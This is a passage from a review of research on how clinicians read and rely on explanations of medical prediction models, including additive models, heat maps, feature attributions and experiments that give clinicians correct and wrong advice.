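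In a GAM without interaction terms, the second assumption would be correct on the log-odds scale. A reader could also take a feature's contribution from the height of its centred curve at the patient's value. Six of the nine people did this with the ICE curves, where it is wrong. With both types of plot, it is a mistake to treat a steep curve as a sign of importance, because the steep part may be far from the patient's value or apply to very few patients. Someone who uses both GAMs and black-box models therefore has to remember which conclusions are valid for each plot.

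Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online, half of them with ICE curves. Six of the ten questions could not be answered from the plot, and the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had only the curves and a short note recognised 16.4% of these questions. People who had first practised with a chatbot that told them when a plot could not answer their question, and why, recognised 34.3%. When the chatbot also provided a different plot that did answer the question, they recognised 60.6%.

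The chatbot was not available during the test, so the participants had learned something about the plots. The group with the full chatbot also did better on questions that the curves could answer, which suggests that they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. Because of the practice, the groups with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the group without one.

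### Which display choices have evidence behind them

The best-supported design choice is to avoid unnecessary kinks in the curves. Kruschel and colleagues measured how kinks affect readers' effort, and the Münster doctors independently complained about fluctuating curves. Using fewer bins would reduce both the kinks and the number of bins too narrow to see. But smoothing can also hide faults. In the income model, a smooth age curve would have been easier to read but would have concealed the spike at 38. Reviewers looking for errors therefore need the detailed curve, even if doctors who use the model see a simpler one.

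Researchers agree less about the vertical scale. Hegselmann and colleagues drew curves and heat maps on the same risk scale and suggest separate scales to make faint heat maps clearer. But in the study of 11 data scientists, many did not notice that the scales differed between plots and misjudged how much each feature contributed. A common scale accurately shows weak interactions as weak. If a heat map needs its own scale, the difference should be labelled prominently.

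The evidence for showing effects as changes in probability comes from the JPMorgan experiment, which did not involve patients or doctors. Software can calculate a patient's exact risk with and without a change in one contribution and show the difference, which avoids linearising the model. None of these studies tested such a display.

Experiments also support adding a note about what a plot cannot show, especially alongside a plot that can answer the reader's question. These experiments, too, involved lay people and credit decisions.

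Other common recommendations are based mainly on what users say they like. In five comments, the Münster doctors praised being able to point at a curve to see its exact value, but the study had no comparison group without this function. Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, collected designs from 43 papers, such as showing a patient's data next to those of similar patients, and discussed them with 12 health professionals. Such interviews can show what clinicians find useful, but not whether they read the display correctly. There are good statistical reasons to include histograms of patient numbers, but the Münster study left them out, so it could not show whether they would have helped the doctors agree.

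## Whether explanations change clinicians' trust and decisions

Clinicians often report that explanations make them trust a model more, but experiments show less consistent effects on their decisions. In two large experiments, explanations did not reliably keep clinicians from following wrong advice. Almost all of this research concerns black-box models and explanations computed after training, so it applies to additive models only indirectly.

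### Trust, agreement and appropriate reliance

Stated trust is how much clinicians say they trust a model, usually by rating a statement on a scale. Agreement is how often their decisions match the model's advice. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A clinician can trust a model and agree with it, yet still rely on it inappropriately by following its advice when it is wrong.

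In this invented example, a model gives yes-or-no advice about 100 patients and is right about 80 of them:

| Doctor | Follows right advice (80 patients) | Follows wrong advice (20 patients) | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all the advice | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Follows 70% of it, right or wrong | 56 | 14 | 70% | 62% |
| Usually notices mistakes | 72 | 5 | 77% | 87% |

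An explanation that persuaded the second doctor to follow all the advice would raise that doctor's accuracy from 62% to 80% without making the doctor better at noticing mistakes. The same explanation would lower the third doctor's from 87% to 80%. If most of the advice in an experiment is right, explanations can therefore seem helpful just because they are persuasive.

Agreement is easy to record, but it includes decisions the doctor would have made anyway. Some researchers therefore ask for a decision before and after the advice. For a quantity such as a drug dose, they can calculate the weight of advice:

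(final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

If a doctor planned to give 10 units, saw a recommendation of 20 and settled on 14, the weight of advice is 0.4, because the dose moved 4 of the 10 units toward the recommendation. This measures how much the advice changed the dose, but not whether it improved it. Measuring appropriate reliance requires cases with known answers, a mixture of right and wrong advice, and a comparison with clinicians who see the advice without an explanation.

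Another design tests whether the content of an explanation matters. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), researchers shuffled the feature contributions in ten cases without telling the doctors. If doctors respond the same way to real and shuffled contributions, they are probably reacting to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

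In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants. Only five studies covered all three types of outcome: performance, attitudes such as trust, and actions such as agreement. Performance was an outcome in 33 studies, attitudes in 20 and actions in 18.

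Clinicians' stated trust in a model may partly reflect whether they already agree with it. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), clinicians' average trust score was 7.55 when they agreed with the model's diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed. Explanations raised trust by about 18%. Trust was almost the same whether the model's prediction was marked as certain (6.95) or uncertain (6.96).

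### Three explanations of the same alarm

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared three types of explanation for a neural network. The network estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. The participants were 39 nurses and physicians from two American academic health systems. They each assessed five synthetic patients and saw all three explanations for every patient, in random order:

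- A feature attribution scores how much each measurement raised or lowered the prediction, compared with a baseline made from other patients.
- A counterfactual shows which measurements would have to change for the patient to leave the top 5% of predicted risk. It might show a lower heart rate and a higher blood pressure.
- A rule lists conditions that are enough to keep the patient in the top 5%, almost regardless of the other measurements.

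Participants rated their agreement with statements about each explanation from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They also ranked the five features they considered most important and could change the ranking after each explanation. The last two columns show the advantage of attributions after adjusting for the order of the explanations, the case and the participants' characteristics.

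| Outcome | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule | Lead over counterfactual | Lead over rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation increased trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Explanation increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Participant understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Number of changes to the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

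All eight leads were statistically significant but small. A lead of 0.17 is equivalent to one rating in six moving up by one step, for example from "neutral" to "agree somewhat". When participants rated each type again at the end, attributions were ahead by 0.24 on trust, but not significantly (P = 0.059).

The display may also have favoured attributions. Brown and colleagues showed the five features with the largest scores, plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule, so the attributions covered five to seven features while the counterfactuals covered three to five. Participants had more chances to notice something new in the attributions, which could explain some of the changes in ranking.

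Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted to see several types of explanation together, and seven of those wanted all three. However, 30 of the 39 preferred a few important features to a complete list.

The study cannot show whether any of the explanations improves decisions. The researchers started with patients whose predicted risk was already very high, altered some measurements to raise it further, and had a physician confirm that the cases looked high-risk. The model called all five patients high-risk, so a participant who accepted every prediction without reading the explanations would never have been wrong. Changes in the ranking show that the explanations influenced participants, but there was no correct ranking to judge the changes against.

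There was also no group without explanations. Participants judged whether an explanation had increased their trust, and such judgements may not match how they would act. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also tested only correct advice, and notes that incorrect advice could impair participants' performance.

### Wrong advice about antidepressants

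In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients in 17 short written cases. Five cases came without advice, eight with a correct recommendation and four with a deliberately wrong one. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves but presented them as the output of machine-learning models.

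Five experienced specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best one (1). Without advice, the clinicians' average score was 0.357. The table gives their scores with advice, for each kind of explanation:

| Explanation | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A note that the advice used the patient's diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
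| Four features from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules relevant to the patient | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice lowered the average score to 0.299, and wrong advice with a list of features lowered it to 0.262. Both were significantly below the score without advice. The experiment does not establish that the list itself did harm, because the score with the list was 0.036 lower than the score for wrong advice without an explanation (0.298), and that difference was not significant. It gives stronger evidence that the explanations failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice than that they misled them.

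The clinicians also made little use of correct advice. A clinician who always followed correct advice, and scored 0.357 on the cases with wrong advice, would have averaged about 0.79 over the 12 cases. The clinicians averaged 0.356, almost exactly their score without advice. They therefore lost many more points by not choosing the best drug when the model recommended it than by following wrong advice.

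Clinicians' stated views of the advice were a poor guide to how they used it. Their confidence was nearly the same with correct advice (3.65 out of 5) as with wrong advice (3.62). Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more useful, but those who called themselves extremely familiar chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar at all.

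Real users might learn to rely on a model more appropriately as they see it succeed and fail. Jacobs and colleagues prevented this by labelling each recommendation as coming from a different model, so that participants would not form a general view of the model's accuracy.

### Biased diagnoses with heat maps

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, randomly assigned 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to see a model's predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause of each patient's acute respiratory failure.

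Each clinician first saw two cases without a model, then six with a model's prediction. Three of the predictions came from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the prediction. For the biased models, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant areas, such as low-density bones.

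Clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments without a model. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

A loss of 11.3 points is large. According to The Hospitalist, clinicians made three assessments per case, one for each diagnosis, so the biased model caused about one extra mistake in the nine assessments it covered. Heat maps reduced the loss by 2.3 points, but the interval for this difference ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they could have undone more than half of the harm or slightly increased it.

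The result is less surprising because the experiment tested a particularly indirect way of revealing a bias. To detect the bias from a heat map, a clinician would have to notice the highlighted bones, realise that low bone density is a sign of age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. Sarah Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating.

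*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which heat maps also added little. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without help from the model, then with its prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but only the first increase was statistically significant.

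### Mixed results across studies

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found ten studies of explanations and clinicians' trust, published up to March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no clear effect in three. In the other two, trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation. These counts give every study equal weight, although one had two physicians and another had 295. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten.

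Explanations can increase clinicians' trust without improving their decisions, or the reverse. In one of the ten studies, 41 physicians and pharmacists assessed recommendations about chemotherapy. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect ones. In another, doctors who were not radiologists diagnosed X-rays more accurately when the advice included markings on the image, yet neither they nor the radiologists became more confident in their diagnoses. None of the ten studies tried to define how much trust would be right.

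The later review by Jackson and colleagues covers studies up to May 2025 and also looks at performance. Of the 13 studies that tested whether explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Some of the variation depends on whether the advice was correct. Two studies found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice, and two others found that explaining wrong advice lowered their trust, as it should. But in three studies, explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the advice was wrong.

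The clinician's experience may also matter. In two studies, experts were less likely than other clinicians to follow wrong advice. In another, explanations helped experts but not others when the model was uncertain. This is plausible, because clinicians can use an explanation to spot a mistake only if they know that the stated reason is a bad one.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, identifies 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the model's competence. One of these varied whether the advice was correct and found that explanations improved overall performance, which counted both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. But three of the 11 reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

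Only two of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues took place in real clinical settings. Most were surveys or simulations, where clinicians have no other patients waiting and cannot harm anyone by accepting bad advice. Some simulations are more realistic than a questionnaire. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), physicians examined a mannequin, reviewed the data for six simulated patients with sepsis and prescribed treatment. They received both safe and unsafe recommendations from a model.

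### When clinicians want an explanation

In surveys, clinicians tend to support explanations in general. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports that 79% of its acute-care respondents agreed that understanding how a model produces its output increases trust, while only 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. Interviews give more detail about when clinicians would look at an explanation.

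Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The clinicians wanted explanations for complex decisions, such as distinguishing pneumonia from chronic lung disease, but saw less need for them in routine ones, such as allocating beds. Several thought junior staff would benefit most. Many wanted explanations that pointed to something they could act on, such as a trend in blood pressure. None of the participants had used AI-based decision support, so their answers reflect expectations.

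In HIV care, some clinicians would look for an explanation mainly when they disagreed with the model. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed 16 doctors, pharmacists, social workers and other staff a prototype that displayed patients' risk of treatment failure. One participant would open the explanation if the model rated a patient as high-risk and the participant did not, but probably not if they agreed. This saves time, but clinicians would miss a mistake whenever they and the model were wrong in the same way.

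Another participant wanted the risk divided into parts, such as 20% from drug use and 15% from homelessness, to decide whether to call a social worker. An additive model can give each feature's contribution, but in log-odds rather than as a share of the risk. A large contribution from homelessness would also not show how much finding the patient a home would lower the risk.

The model in Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, is the closest of these to an additive model. It suggests one of four treatments to applicants to a Danish online clinic for depression and anxiety disorders. The model runs 100 times with small random changes, and a plot shows how much the probabilities vary. It combines the answers within each questionnaire into a score, then adds up the weighted scores and some facts about the applicant.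 The log-odds of one treatment against another in each run are therefore a sum of contributions, mostly from groups of related questions.

Five of the clinic's nine screening staff, all psychologists, tried the model on four invented applicants. They liked the familiar questionnaire scores and the lists of features for and against each treatment. For one applicant, the list showed that the main reason for suggesting phobia treatment was an answer several of them had overlooked. One said, "So, they answered yes. Oh, didn't see that." Here the explanation helped because it directed the psychologists to information they could check themselves.

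They trusted the model to send clear cases to an interview, but not to reject applicants or make a diagnosis. They objected that it ignored what applicants had written in their own words, which might mention a risk of suicide. They also wanted evidence of its accuracy, which the researchers had not given them. One psychologist came to trust the model more, partly because its suggestions matched their own. Kelly and colleagues warn that such early agreement may encourage confirmation bias.

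### When two explanations disagree

Different post hoc methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. Rahman and colleagues showed their participants two examples from a model that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's vital signs will trigger a hospital alarm. For one patient, one method ranked the vital sign that later triggered the alarm as the main factor, while the other method did not list it. For the other patient, both methods listed the sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

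The disagreement did not worry most participants, who cared more about whether the prediction was accurate. They would examine the patient in either case, and one doctor pointed out that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. Some preferred the explanation that matched their own view of the patient, but this does not show that the explanation describes the model correctly.

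Both predictions in the exercise were correct, so ignoring the disagreement did no harm. For a false alarm, one method might give a reason a nurse would recognise as irrelevant, while another might give a convincing one. Rahman and colleagues suggest studying cases in which the prediction itself conflicts with the clinician's reasoning.

An additive model doesn't need a post hoc explanation method, but retraining it can change how it divides credit between correlated features. Doctors could then see different explanations for nearly the same predictions, and these interviews suggest many would accept this if the predictions stayed accurate.

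### Whether explanation is necessary

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications that argue for or against requiring explanations. They found no consensus and no trend over time. The philosopher Alex John London argues that accuracy matters more than explanation, because choosing a less accurate model can cause avoidable illness and death. By contrast, the philosopher Luciano Floridi would add "explicability" to the four usual principles of medical ethics: autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice.

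Those who think validated performance is enough without an explanation compare models to drugs. Doctors prescribed paracetamol and many antidepressants because experience and trials showed that they worked, long before anyone fully understood how. Critics reply that a model's accuracy may not carry over to other hospitals, whereas the results of a drug trial usually do. One model for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

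Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures call for better training data and testing, not explanations. A doctor can check whether a patient resembles those in the training data without knowing how the model works, and a convincing explanation can accompany a wrong prediction. The Thai example supports their view, since a trial run in that hospital would have revealed the problem and an explanation of each prediction probably would not have.

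Other failures are harder to find by testing. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) supports its argument with the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model of deaths in intensive care in which a priest's visit strongly predicted that the patient would soon die. Both patterns improve predictions on past records, so an ordinary test would not expose them, but the second stops working if priests begin to visit patients at other times.

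These examples support inspecting a model before anyone uses it, whereas the experiments with wrong advice tested only the practice of explaining each prediction to a busy doctor. A hospital could reasonably require a readable model for its reviewers and still treat bedside explanations as optional.

Blackman and Veerapen also object that many arguments for explanation assume the model decides alone, whereas a doctor would normally combine its output with other information. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues weakens this objection, because biased predictions made participants less accurate even though they also had the patients' symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and X-rays.

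### What may apply to additive models

Little of this evidence comes from additive models. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 29 used images or video, 26 used deep learning and only two used traditional machine learning. Three of the ten studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed used tabular data. Jacobs and colleagues invented their model's advice, and Jabbour and colleagues explained predictions with heat maps. The Danish model adds up contributions, but only five psychologists tried it, and the study did not measure whether they could recognise wrong predictions.

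Findings about how people react to a list of reasons are the most likely to apply to additive models. The model's contributions for one patient look much like the feature attributions that Brown and colleagues tested, or the four features in the antidepressant study. Clinicians may find these contributions easy to follow but could also accept a wrong prediction because the reasons sound sensible. Data scientists accepted a planted fault in a GAM's curve in much the same way.

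An accurate explanation of the model's calculation also does not help with every kind of mistake. Suppose a model gives a patient a low risk because their age, blood pressure and laboratory results are normal, but the patient has taken an unrecorded overdose. Every contribution is correct and plausible, but the prediction is wrong. The doctor would need to know what information the model lacks, as the Danish psychologists did when they asked about applicants' own words.

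Additive models have a clearer advantage when the mistake is in a curve. If an additive model used the same rule about age as the biased pneumonia model, its age curve would jump at 80. A reviewer could see the jump without interpreting highlighted bones on an X-ray, and could correct the curve before any doctor received the model's advice. But the reviewer would have to recognise the jump as a fault, and the doctors who judged curves in Münster rarely agreed on which ones to keep.
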